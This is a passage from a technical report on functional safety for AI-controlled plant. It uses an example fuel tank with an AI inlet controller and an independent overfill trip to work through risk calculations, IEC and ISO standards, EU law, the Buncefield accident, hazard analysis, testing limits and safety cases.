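The people who plan maintenance may not know that somebody has installed an AI controller. If the controller raises the demand rate tenfold and the maintenance system doubles the test interval, the risk can rise almost 20-fold, even though each project looks acceptable on its own. The owner should treat the test interval as part of the barrier's design and repeat the whole calculation before anyone changes the interval.

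### Are the numbers worth calculating?

Critics can fairly object that these calculations give a false impression of precision, because the tank's demand rate, failure rate and common-cause share are all assumptions. If the AI controller causes between 0.1 and 1 demands a year, λ could be three times higher or lower than 10⁻⁶, and β lies between 2 and 10 per cent, the double trip allows between 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.5 × 10⁻³ overflows a year. That range runs from far below the target to 15 times the target.

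Real analyses have had similar problems. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive produced after the Buncefield explosion, examines how fuel storage companies were applying the method. According to the Process Safety Leadership Group, the problems included overly optimistic human error rates, double counting of operators, unjustified figures for valve reliability and no allowance for common-cause failures. Several of these mistakes make a tank look safer than it is. Companies made them when analysing ordinary controllers, with which they had much more experience than anyone has with AI.

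Even so, the calculation can expose a missing barrier when the inputs are rough guesses. To estimate the operator's PFD for the AI-controlled tank, the analyst has to ask which alarm will sound, how much time is left and how the operator will stop the flow. The operator has 70 seconds, so the analyst cannot give a convincing answer, and a better estimate of λ would not change that. Without the operator as a barrier, the requirement for the trip is ten times stricter, whatever the demand rate.

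The standards also replace some unknown numbers with cautious limits, such as the once-in-ten-years rule and the factor of 10 for operators. These limits are crude, but they stop a company from using a high estimate of its AI controller's reliability to make up for a missing barrier. Where no limit applies, the Process Safety Leadership Group tells analysts to vary their assumptions and see how much the result changes. The tank's owner could vary the demand rate first, because it is the least certain number.

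The method is therefore more useful for comparing designs and finding gaps than for predicting how often the tank will overflow. An owner should be especially sceptical when somebody uses it to argue for removing a barrier, since a single optimistic guess about the AI controller may be enough to make the barrier look unnecessary.

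## What standards and laws require

Several of the limits in the tank's risk calculation, including the once-in-ten-years rule for the controller's failures, come from standards. Standards describe methods that engineers have agreed on, and they are usually not laws. Safety laws tend to require a result, such as adequate barriers, and let the company choose the method.

Section 5 of Norway's Management Regulations requires offshore petroleum companies to have barriers that can detect a dangerous condition, stop it from developing and limit the harm. If more than one barrier is necessary, the barriers must be sufficiently independent of each other. Staff must know which barriers exist and which are out of action, and the company must compensate for any that are missing or weakened. The section does not mention AI, so it applies to a learned controller as it does to any other.

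The barrier memorandum from the regulator, PSA, only explains this rule. In it, PSA states that the memorandum adds no requirements, is not part of the regulations and is not the basis for audits. Official guidelines to the Norwegian regulations recommend particular standards. A company may use another method if it documents that the result is at least as good.

Other countries have similar arrangements. British inspectors treat the process industry's safety standard as good practice, and American rules for hazardous chemicals require equipment to follow generally accepted engineering practice. A company that ignores a voluntary standard may therefore have to justify that decision after an accident.

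### Control functions and safety functions

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety functions that use electrical or electronic equipment, including computers. IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants.

Both treat normal control and protection differently. A safety function needs a SIL, and its developers must write a specification, check the design and software against it, and control every later change. Under IEC 61508, a control function needs no SIL if the owner meets four conditions:

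1. The owner supports the claimed rate of dangerous failures with operating data or analysis.
2. The claimed rate is no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is the source of the once-in-ten-years rule.
3. The owner identifies the reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures of the control system and designs the safety functions to handle them.
4. The control system is separate from the safety functions and independent of them.

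If the owner cannot meet these conditions, the control system itself counts as safety-related and needs a SIL.

These conditions make it much easier to use AI for control than for protection. At the tank, the owner can assume that the AI controller may hold the inlet fully open at any moment, instead of trying to list every mistake the neural network could make. The trip calculation already assumes this. The failure rate is harder to justify because a new controller has no operating record. The owner can start with a pessimistic rate and count the trips to check it.

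The advantage disappears if the AI controller can interfere with the trip. Under IEC 61511, any hardware or software that could impair a safety function is part of the safety system and must meet the same requirements. If the owner ran the neural network on the trip's computer to save money, without proven separation between the two programs, the network would need the same rigour as the trip logic.

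A learned model can hardly meet those requirements, because its developers do not write down in advance what it should do for every input. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has one reference to AI in its software tables, which advises against using AI to correct faults in safety functions at SIL 2 or higher.

### Three ways to combine AI with safety functions

The most detailed international guidance is a technical report called TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) is the original, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adopts it without changes. It covers three relations between AI and safety functions:

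- AI forms part of the safety function.
- A safety function without AI protects equipment that an AI system controls.
- Engineers use AI to design or develop the safety function.

The tank is an example of AI-controlled equipment with a conventional safety function. The report proposes a more detailed classification with six usage levels, based on how closely the AI is connected to the safety function. The examples in the table are invented.

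| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automatic decisions | A learned model decides when the shut-off valve closes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model reports that a trip sensor seems faulty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the trip logic |
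| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes a program that displays the trip sensor's condition |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | The AI controller changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A model on a separate network forecasts sales |

The tank's AI controller belongs at level C, not level D, even though no wire connects it to the trip. The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as this controller does. The trip contains no AI and needs no usage level.

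The report also divides AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I:** Engineers can develop and review the technology using existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** Existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods can fill the gap.

One system can contain parts from different classes. The software library that multiplies numbers for a neural network may be in class I, because programmers can check it like other code. The trained network is more likely to be in class II or III. A formula with three coefficients fitted to data might also be in class I, because an engineer can inspect its behaviour over the whole range of inputs.

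For class II, the report recommends working through three stages: collecting data, training the model and using it to produce outputs. At each stage, engineers decide which properties they need, choose methods to achieve them and set criteria for accepting the results. If a model were to help the tank's trip recognise faulty sensors, they might require the training data to include stuck and wrongly calibrated sensors, then limit how many of these faults the trained model may miss. The report describes possible methods, but the engineers still have to justify their limit.

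### Classifying the tank's controller

A deep neural network controlling the tank would be used at level C and could well be in class III. According to the report's example table, no known set of methods sufficiently reduces the risk of class III technology at any level from A1 to C. A strict reader could conclude that the owner is not allowed to use such a controller, even with an independent trip.

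That conclusion seems too strict. The report lists conventional protection of AI-controlled equipment as one of its three relations, and it presents the table only as an example. The trip limits the harm from a bad command regardless of how well anyone understands the network, but it does not limit how often it has to act.

One solution is to design the trip for the highest possible demand rate. The shut-off valve stays closed until somebody resets it, so the AI controller can cause at most one demand per delivery, or about one a week. For weekly demands, the limit calculated earlier was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, near the strict end of SIL 3. If the trip met that limit, the AI controller could not raise the overflow rate above the target, and the owner would have a good argument for level D. But the existing single trip's dangerous failure rate is about 90 times the limit.

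The choice of level also affects whether the AI controller may keep learning during operation. In the report's table, this is possible only at level D, and at the other levels training has to end before the system goes into use. Winther and Fredriksen would let an AI controller keep learning as long as the plant has an independent safety function. The report's stricter rule makes sense for the tank, because further learning could change the demand rate after the owner has calculated how reliable the trip must be.

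### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC has been preparing a third edition of IEC 61508, and the drafts add AI to the standard. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1, contains the general requirements and refers to AI through "software technology classes" I, II and III. The draft of Part 4 adds definitions of these classes.

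The drafts differ on which classes of software the standard covers. BSI, the British standards body, published a draft scope of Part 1 for comment. It includes class I software, and class II software if developers meet the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs class III software. The draft scope of Part 3, also published by BSI, includes all three classes.

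The wording of Part 1 fits better with TR 5469, which defines class III by the lack of adequate methods. Listing class III in the scope of Part 3 does not provide those methods. Until the final text settles this, a company should assume it cannot obtain a SIL for a class III model, even if the computer running it meets one.

Part 1 itself adds little for AI developers to follow. IEC's summary of the changes describes the treatment of AI as a clarification of the scope, with references to guidance elsewhere. The edition also introduces independence requirements for the people who check a safety function, and more detailed competence requirements for staff. These changes may be more relevant than the new AI terms to a company where the same team trains the AI controller and checks the safety trip.

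As of October 2026, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still in force. According to IEC, the final vote on Part 1 of the new edition is due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, which covers hardware, in May. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the whole new edition.

TS 22440 is also unfinished. The project began as a single document, but ISO/IEC deleted that version in May 2024 and split the work into parts. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, and according to DIN, the German standards body, developers should use it with the applicable functional safety standards. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. BSI reports that a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. This collaboration should help the series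 fit the third edition.

The third edition's rule for class II depends on TS 22440. If IEC publishes the edition before TS 22440 is out, developers of class II software will be referred to requirements they cannot yet buy or read in final form.

In Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), functional safety specialist Anton Alexeev points out that nobody has settled how much statistical testing is enough for an algorithm whose behaviour is not fully predictable. He seems to think an answer is a long way off.

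### Machinery standards

Safety functions on machines usually have to act more often than those in process plants. A tank's automatic shutdown may not be needed for years, whereas the light curtain in front of a factory robot may have to stop the robot several times a day.

Two standards cover such safety functions. ISO 13849-1 grades them by performance level, from a to e (the strictest), and covers hydraulic, pneumatic, mechanical and electronic parts. IEC 62061 uses SIL 1 to SIL 3 but not SIL 4, because a single machine is not expected to cause a catastrophe on the scale of a chemical plant accident. Since its 2021 revision, IEC 62061 has also covered non-electrical technology (IEC, 2021). Its latest version, *Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2026), includes a second amendment from March 2026.

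A robot whose movements are planned by an AI system can have the same kind of barrier as the tank. If someone breaks the beam of a light curtain, a conventional circuit cuts power to the motors, whatever movement the AI system has planned. The designer calculates the performance level of the light curtain and the circuit, not of the AI system.

Replacing the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognises people is much harder, because the network becomes part of the safety function. For complex software at the highest integrity levels, both machinery standards refer designers to IEC 61508, so its lack of methods for learned models is a problem here too.

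In the EU, the European Commission can list a standard as harmonised with a particular law. A manufacturer that follows the standard can then presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The two machinery standards have had this status under the old Machinery Directive. According to Gofore, IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, although companies use it widely.

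### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027 and is directly binding in every member state. It defines a safety component as a physical or digital part, including software, that performs a safety function, is sold separately, endangers people if it fails, and is not needed for the machine to operate.

This definition distinguishes an AI controller from a monitor quite well. A robot cannot work without the software that plans its movements, so an AI planner is normally not a safety component. A separately sold camera system that stops the robot when someone approaches is a safety component, because the robot could move without it.

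If a safety component uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", an independent body must assess it before the manufacturer can sell it. The same applies to a self-evolving safety function built into a machine, but the assessment covers only that function. It is debatable whether a model counts as self-evolving if its training ended at the factory. A cautious manufacturer would ask the assessment body before finishing the design.

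An AI planner that is not a safety component must still meet the rules for control systems. It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Changes to settings or rules, including changes during learning, must not lead to hazardous situations. This last requirement resembles Koelemij's rule that an AI system must not have authority to change its own barriers, but unlike that rule, it is legally binding.

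The regulation excludes mobile offshore units and the machinery installed on them, so it won't cover the positioning system of a floating drilling rig. It probably doesn't cover the storage tank either, because a tank is not a machine, although the pump that fills it is.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component more broadly, as a part that either performs a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. An AI controller might meet the second criterion even though nobody intended it as protection. A manufacturer with an independent barrier can argue that a failure of the controller alone endangers nobody, but a regulator could read the definition differently.

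An AI safety component in a product is "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, only if the AI system or the product also needs an independent assessment under the applicable product law. A learned camera system that needs such an assessment under the Machinery Regulation would meet both conditions, but an AI planner protected by a conventional light curtain usually would not.

The Act also classifies safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, by a separate route that covers road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, these components protect the infrastructure or people, but the system can function without them. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. A learned monitor in a waterworks could therefore be high-risk while the AI controller that runs the pumps is not. The less powerful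 system would then face the stricter rules, contrary to the usual expectation but consistent with IEC 61508, under which protection has to meet the higher standard.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must also make the system robust, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. The Act sets no failure rate, so compliance does not show that a learned monitor achieves any particular risk reduction factor, such as 10.

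According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed its high-risk duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU laws.

Machine builders need to check where the amended Act places machinery before planning around the 2028 date, because the placement affects which duties they must prepare for. The original Act put machinery in the group of products that had to meet the high-risk requirements directly, while aircraft and cars were in a group that would receive AI requirements through their own laws. Industry groups wanted legislators to move machinery to the second group, since it already has its own regulation. In either case, the Machinery Regulation applies from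 January 2027.

### Guidance for assurance and aviation

DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, first published in 2023, covers the assurance of AI-enabled systems. It is voluntary unless a contract or an authority requires it. A company starts with a claim, such as "the AI controller does not cause more than one demand a year", and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. The evidence may concern the training data, the software, the operators or the equipment around the AI. The method is useful for systems that do not fit an older standard, but the strength of the argument depends on the quality of the evidence. DNV sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

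ASTM F3269, the standard that describes run-time assurance for aircraft, is voluntary too. Aviation authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration can accept an industry standard as a way to show that an aircraft meets their rules. A manufacturer relying on F3269 must get that acceptance for its own project, and following the standard does not by itself permit the aircraft to fly.

F3269 is attractive because aviation's usual software standard, DO-178C, expects developers to trace code back to written requirements. They can do this for a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller, but not meaningfully for millions of learned parameters. With run-time assurance, they can ask the authority to rely mainly on the parts they can trace. They still have to convince the authority that the monitor detects every dangerous situation in time.

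### Legal status and remaining gaps

The table gives the status of each document as of October 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Norwegian Management Regulations, section 5 | Binding on petroleum companies |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Voluntary, but regulators may use them as a benchmark |
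| ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061 | Voluntary, and can help show compliance with EU machinery law |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary, and an aviation authority must accept its use |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Guidance, unless a contract or authority requires it |
| PSA's barrier memorandum | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance, without requirements |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft |

No standard in the table gives developers an established way to use a class III model as a safety function. This also affects learned safety filters, such as the one Zhang and colleagues tested on a humanoid robot. A company cannot use good test results to assign such a filter a SIL.

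There is also no standard method for estimating how often an AI controller will cause a demand, and retraining makes the rate harder to estimate. IEC 61508 requires a formal procedure for changing a safety function, but the procedure doesn't cover an AI controller without a SIL. The tank's owner could replace the model every month without following the procedure, as long as the trip stayed the same, even though each new model might have a different demand rate. The owner should therefore require a review of the risk calculation before anyone installs a retrained model.

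## Specifying and testing a barrier

A tank can have the separate trip that the standards call for and still overflow if someone specifies, installs or tests the trip incorrectly. A tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England, had such a trip when it overflowed in December 2005.

### The Buncefield overfill

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account by the two British regulators that investigated the accident. An automatic gauge showed the tank's level in the control room and could set off three alarms as the level rose. An independent high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

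A delivery of petrol began at 18:50 on 10 December. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the display showed a constant level while the tank went on filling. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when to act, but none of the three alarms sounded. The switch did not respond either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour cloud was about 360 metres across when it exploded shortly after six. Over 40 people were injured. Nobody died, but the explosion happened on a Sunday morning, when the industrial estate next door was fairly quiet.

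The switch had a test lever that was horizontal in normal operation. Raising it simulated a full tank and set off the alarm. Lowering it disabled the switch, because that position was meant for tanks where the same device detects low levels. A padlock should have held the lever horizontal, but the supplier never explained this to the contractor that installed the switch. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. A technician could therefore test the switch, hear the alarm and leave the tank unprotected.

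The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, but nobody found the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened. The supervisors' screen also had a red emergency stop button, and several of them did not know that it had never worked.

An AI controller that relied on the stuck gauge would also have kept filling the tank. The switch was independent of the gauge, as it should have been, but its independence did not help once the lever was down.

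### Finding the unsafe commands

Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to safety requirements that did not cover all the hazards. They report that none of the accidents came from a failure to check the system against its requirements. Engineers therefore need a systematic way to find hazards before they write requirements.

Process companies usually use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to identify what a barrier must protect against. A team of engineers and operators goes through the design part by part, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and level. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what protection exists. For a tank with an AI-controlled inlet, "more level" would lead them to a sensor that reads a metre low, which causes the controller to keep the inlet open when the tank is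 nearly full.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands instead. The analysts define the harm they want to prevent and draw the system as a set of control loops, including the people and the safety functions. They then examine each command. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous. The table applies them to the tank.

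| Type of hazardous command | Example at the tank |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The AI controller does not close the inlet as the level approaches the rim |
| An unsafe command is given | The AI controller commands the inlet fully open while the trip is holding the shut-off valve closed |
| The command comes too early or too late | The AI controller starts closing the inlet at 9.9 m, when the valve needs 30 seconds |
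| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The AI controller stops closing the inlet when it is still 5 per cent open |

The command in the second row does no harm at first, since the shut-off valve is closed. But suppose customers draw the level down to 9.5 m and then stop, and the operator resets the trip. The inlet is already wide open, so the level is back at 9.70 m about 20 seconds after full flow resumes, and the trip has to act again, even though the sensor, the valves and the trip all work and the operator has followed the procedure. A HAZOP team that studies the level control and the trip separately could easily miss this problem.

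After finding the unsafe command, the analysts look for reasons the controller might give it. The AI controller's training may never have included a closed shut-off valve, or the controller may receive no signal that the trip has acted. The analysts then turn the result into a requirement, in this case that the trip must block a reset unless the inlet valve is closed.

### Do barrier models miss too much?

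System-safety researchers think the older methods overlook problems like the reset problem. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that HAZOP, fault trees, bow-tie diagrams and standard probabilistic risk assessment assume a set of accident causes that is no longer complete. Analysts use these methods mainly to find things that break, but in a complex system full of software, an accident can also happen when every component does what its designers specified.

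The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect landing, but they also gave brief false signals when the legs unfolded. The software requirements left this out, and the software probably treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

The criticism also applies to Buncefield. A barrier diagram would show the gauge (with its alarms) and the switch as two failed barriers. DNV GL's *CAST Analysis Of The Buncefield Incident* (2016), which uses an accident investigation method related to STPA, shows the defect log as information that should have passed from the control room to the operations manager. It lists 14 gauge faults in three months as defects that nobody communicated. This analysis better explains why the site kept using an unreliable gauge.

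Still, the tank's trip responds to a high level whatever caused it, so it also protects against interactions that nobody foresaw. The criticism is strongest where the barrier takes part in the interaction, as in the reset example, and where the risk calculation treats related events as independent, so that an owner who expects one demand a year may get two in ten minutes.

STPA also has a gap. It gives no frequencies, so the owner cannot use it to determine whether the trip has to work 99 times in 100 or 9,999 times in 10,000. It is sensible to use both methods. STPA can find the unsafe commands, including those that involve the trip, and a bow-tie diagram can show which barrier deals with each one. Layers of protection analysis then sets the reliability each barrier needs. Leveson calls for wider assumptions about causes, which is compatible with keeping an independent trip.

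### Writing the requirement

The table is a sample specification for the tank's trip. It describes two trips, each with its own sensor, logic solver and shut-off valve, because a double trip tested every five months was the only arrangement in the risk calculation that met the target at full inflow.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Measured variable | Liquid level, from two continuous sensors that the AI controller does not use |
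| Limit | Each shut-off valve closes when its own sensor reads 9.70 m or more |
| Response time | At most 40 seconds from the limit to full closure, of which the valve may take 30 |
| Safe state | Both shut-off valves closed; loss of power or air also closes them |
| PFD | At most 10⁻⁴ for the two trips together, with no more than one demand a year |
| Sensor fault | A missing or out-of-range signal closes the valve. An alarm sounds if the sensors differ by more than 0.10 m, or if a reading stays constant while the flow meters show a net inflow, and the operator then stops the delivery |
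| Bypass | Never during a delivery. At other times, one trip at a time, with a key, a named approver and an eight-hour limit. The AI controller has no access |
| Reset | By hand, and only if the level is below 9.0 m and a switch on the inlet valve shows that it is closed |
| Test interval | Five months, from sensor to valve, including a measurement of the closing time |

A tester can check every line of the specification. A shut-off valve that takes 31 seconds to close fails the test, even though it looks in good condition. If the owner expects the valve to slow with age, the specification should include the longer closing time and the lower limit from the start.

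The sensors may differ by 0.10 m because each can be wrong by 0.05 m in either direction. The alarm for a constant reading addresses the fault at Buncefield. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauge used there could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but the site had not upgraded.

The specification's line on probability of failure on demand (PFD) also allows the AI controller to cause at most one demand a year, so more than one trip a year breaches the specification even if the trip works every time.

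A specification should also name every small part the function depends on. At Buncefield, this would have included the padlock. The contractor's staff might then have fitted it, and a technician would have had a reason to check it after each test. Hauge and Øien recommend that companies decide during the barrier's design how and how often they will verify each requirement, since the information systems needed for this must be ready before operation starts.

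### Checking the trip, from drawing to service

A mistake costs the least to fix when it is found in a design review, where people who did not design the trip compare the drawings with the specification. A reviewer of the Buncefield switch could have asked why a high-level switch had a position for detecting low levels. After the accident, the supplier added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal. A review could have led to the same change years earlier.

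Engineers can then prove the logic is correct. Suppose the level reading for one of the two trips has 1,001 possible values, from 0 to 10 m in 1 cm steps. The logic also depends on four yes-or-no conditions: whether the signal is valid, whether somebody is pressing reset, whether the inlet valve is closed and whether the trip has already acted. That makes 1,001 × 2⁴ = 16,016 combinations. A computer can check every one and confirm, for example, that the logic never opens the shut-off valve while the level is at or above 9.70 m. Larger monitors need mathematical methods that cover many combinations at once.

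*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the limits of proof. A proof can contain an error. More fundamentally, it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real equipment may differ from that description. At Buncefield, for example, a proof of the logic would still have been valid with the lever down, even though the high-level switch could not work in that position.

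Fault injection tests some of what the proof leaves out. Testers disconnect a sensor, freeze its reading, cut the power or delay a signal, and check that the trip responds as specified. They can also replace the AI controller with a short program that always commands the inlet fully open. This is a harder test of the trip than the AI controller is likely to provide, and it does not depend on the model version.

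Testers choose these faults one by one, so they may miss a dangerous combination that a search in simulation can find. The search program varies the inflow, the sensor errors, the valve's closing time and the customers' withdrawals, simulates a delivery, and uses the result to choose conditions that might push the level higher. For the trip alone, engineers already know the worst case from the trip-setting calculation, so a peak above 10.00 m would mean that either the calculation or the simulator is wrong. The search is more useful for finding the conditions in which the AI controller causes demands. But it produces examples of failure rather than a probability, and it may miss some failures even if it finds none.

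Acceptance tests check the installed equipment. A technician can test some types of sensor by raising the liquid in a small chamber connected to the sensor, instead of overfilling the tank. The test should run through the whole chain, including closing the valve against the actual flow, because a simulated signal at the logic solver tests neither the sensor nor its wiring. The red button at Buncefield, which the contractor never tested, would have failed such a test.

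Proof tests repeat much of this in service, and they can do harm as well as good. The usual PFD formula assumes that a trip works just after a test. Suppose instead that one test in 50 leaves a trip disabled until the next one. Even if these mistakes were independent for the two trips, both would be disabled with probability

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004,

which is four times the permitted PFD before counting any equipment failures. If a second person checks each trip after the test and catches nine mistakes in ten, the figure drops to 0.000004. In practice the same technician probably tests both trips on the same day, so the mistakes would not be independent and the real figures would be worse.

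### How much can failure-free tests prove?

It is tempting to skip the argument about design and simply test the trip until everybody trusts it. This works for modest claims. Suppose the trip fails on a fraction *p* of demands, and each demand is independent of the others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give the probability of at least one failure in *n* trials as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of none is

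(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.01, the probability of seeing no failures falls below 5 per cent after 299 trials. About 300 demands without a failure therefore support a PFD below 10⁻² at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a trip with a PFD of 10⁻² or worse would pass such a test less than one time in 20. Supporting the specified PFD of 10⁻⁴ with the same confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure.

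For a function that works continuously, the probability of *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*), where λ is the failure rate per hour. This drops to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 3:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| PFD below 10⁻² | About 300 demands |
| PFD below 10⁻⁴ | About 30,000 demands |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁴ failures an hour | About 3 × 10⁴ hours (3.4 years) |
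| Fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures an hour | About 3 × 10⁸ hours (34,000 years) |

Testing many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli consider a flight system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

Littlewood and Strigini also examine whether engineers could test for a shorter time by fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from an experimental program and found that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the same requirement. Finding the last of those faults alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. They explain that testing reveals the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures, and removing each one improves the program less.

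Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that a system that has run for a certain time without a failure has an even chance of running for the same time again, if nothing else is known about it. After three years without a trip, the tank's owner would then have only even odds of three more. To claim better odds, the owner needs other evidence, such as a simple design or long experience with similar equipment.

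The trip's logic is one of the easier cases to test. If a simulated demand takes a second, 30,000 of them take a little over eight hours. The valve is harder, because 30,000 closures at 30 seconds each would take more than ten days and might wear it out. For software in general, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each response was correct. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, that later papers had attributed to them, because what engineers can demonstrate varies from system to system.

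Statistical tests are much less convincing for the AI controller than for the trip, because the test conditions have to match real operation, including how often each situation occurs. Testers can easily define a demand on the trip as the level rising to 9.70 m, but nobody knows how often the AI controller will encounter each combination of deliveries, withdrawals and worn equipment.

### The safety case

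No single test is enough, so the owner has to combine the evidence. One way to do this is with a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, favour such arguments for AI because the usual SIL tables list the methods to use but not how effective those methods have to be. They add that learned models typically misclassify between one input in ten and one in a thousand, far more than the stricter SILs would permit.

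Goal structuring notation is a way of drawing the argument. Rectangles contain goals, which are the claims to be proven. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal follows from smaller ones. Circles contain the evidence, and other symbols mark context and assumptions. For the tank, the diagram could contain the following:

- **Goal 1:** The tank overflows at most once in 10,000 years. *Context:* 50 deliveries a year and a greatest net inflow of 0.5 m³/s. *Strategy:* Show that demands are rare, that the trip is reliable and that the two are independent.
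  - **Goal 2:** The AI controller and its equipment cause at most one demand a year. *Evidence:* simulated deliveries, and the count of trips in service.
  - **Goal 3:** The double trip fails on at most one demand in 10,000. *Evidence:* the reliability calculation, the proof of the logic, fault injection and proof-test records.
  - **Goal 4:** Nothing in the AI controller can disable the trip or change its settings. *Evidence:* wiring drawings, and attempts to reach the trip from the controller's network.

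The diagram makes gaps easier to see. Winther and Fredriksen draw such diagrams for a plant before and after it adds an AI controller. If the plant has an independent safety function, the only addition in the second diagram corresponds to Goal 4. The tank also needs Goal 2, because Goal 1 does not follow from Goals 3 and 4 alone.

A neat diagram can rest on poor evidence. The company operating the Buncefield site submitted a safety report that was written by a contractor and never scrutinised by the company's board. The Competent Authority found that parts of the report described what the company hoped to do rather than what happened on site. Auditors had checked that management systems existed but not whether anybody used them. Anyone reviewing the tank's safety case should therefore inspect the trip in person and ask to see the record of its last test.

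### Rechecking after retraining

Retraining the AI controller removes much of the support for Goal 2, because the trip count comes from the old model. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty with ordinary software, where a repair can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much worse the program may become. The only direct way to regain confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time. An owner who retrains every month will never collect the three years of records needed to support a claim of one demand a year.

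How much the owner has to recheck depends on what else has changed:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New training data only | The demand rate, using simulated deliveries that include every situation that has caused a trip before |
| New reward | The demand rate, and the hazard analysis for behaviour that the new reward encourages |
| New input, such as a delivery schedule | The hazard analysis for a wrong or missing input, and any new connection to the trip |
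| New computer, operating system or network | Independence from the trip, including the relevant fault injection tests |
| More deliveries or a higher inflow, with the same model | The demand rate, the trip setting and the response time |

The proof of the trip's logic and the measured closing time remain valid in the first three cases, provided nobody has altered the trip.

The last row is easy to forget because nobody has changed the AI controller. Buncefield's throughput had quadrupled since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline filling the tank rose from 550 to 900 m³ an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. The site also replaced its high-level switches in 2004 without formally reviewing how the change would affect testing.

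Before a new model takes control, the owner can run it alongside the old one for a few weeks with its commands disconnected, and examine the cases where the two disagree. This doesn't show how the tank would have responded to the new commands, so the simulated deliveries are still necessary. It also makes sense to keep the old model ready to reinstall, and to restart the count of trips on the day of the change.

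This procedure is impossible for a controller that keeps learning during operation, since there is no finished version to test. Its owner should instead design the trip on the assumption that it will have to act at every delivery.

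## When safety depends on the AI itself

A level sensor can detect that a tank is nearly full, but no comparable sensor can detect that somebody is standing under a crane hook or about to step off a kerb. People recognise these dangers by looking, and the machines that come closest use learned perception, meaning models trained to interpret camera images or other sensor data. Automatic protection against such dangers therefore usually contains a learned model, and the barrier fails if that model misses the person.

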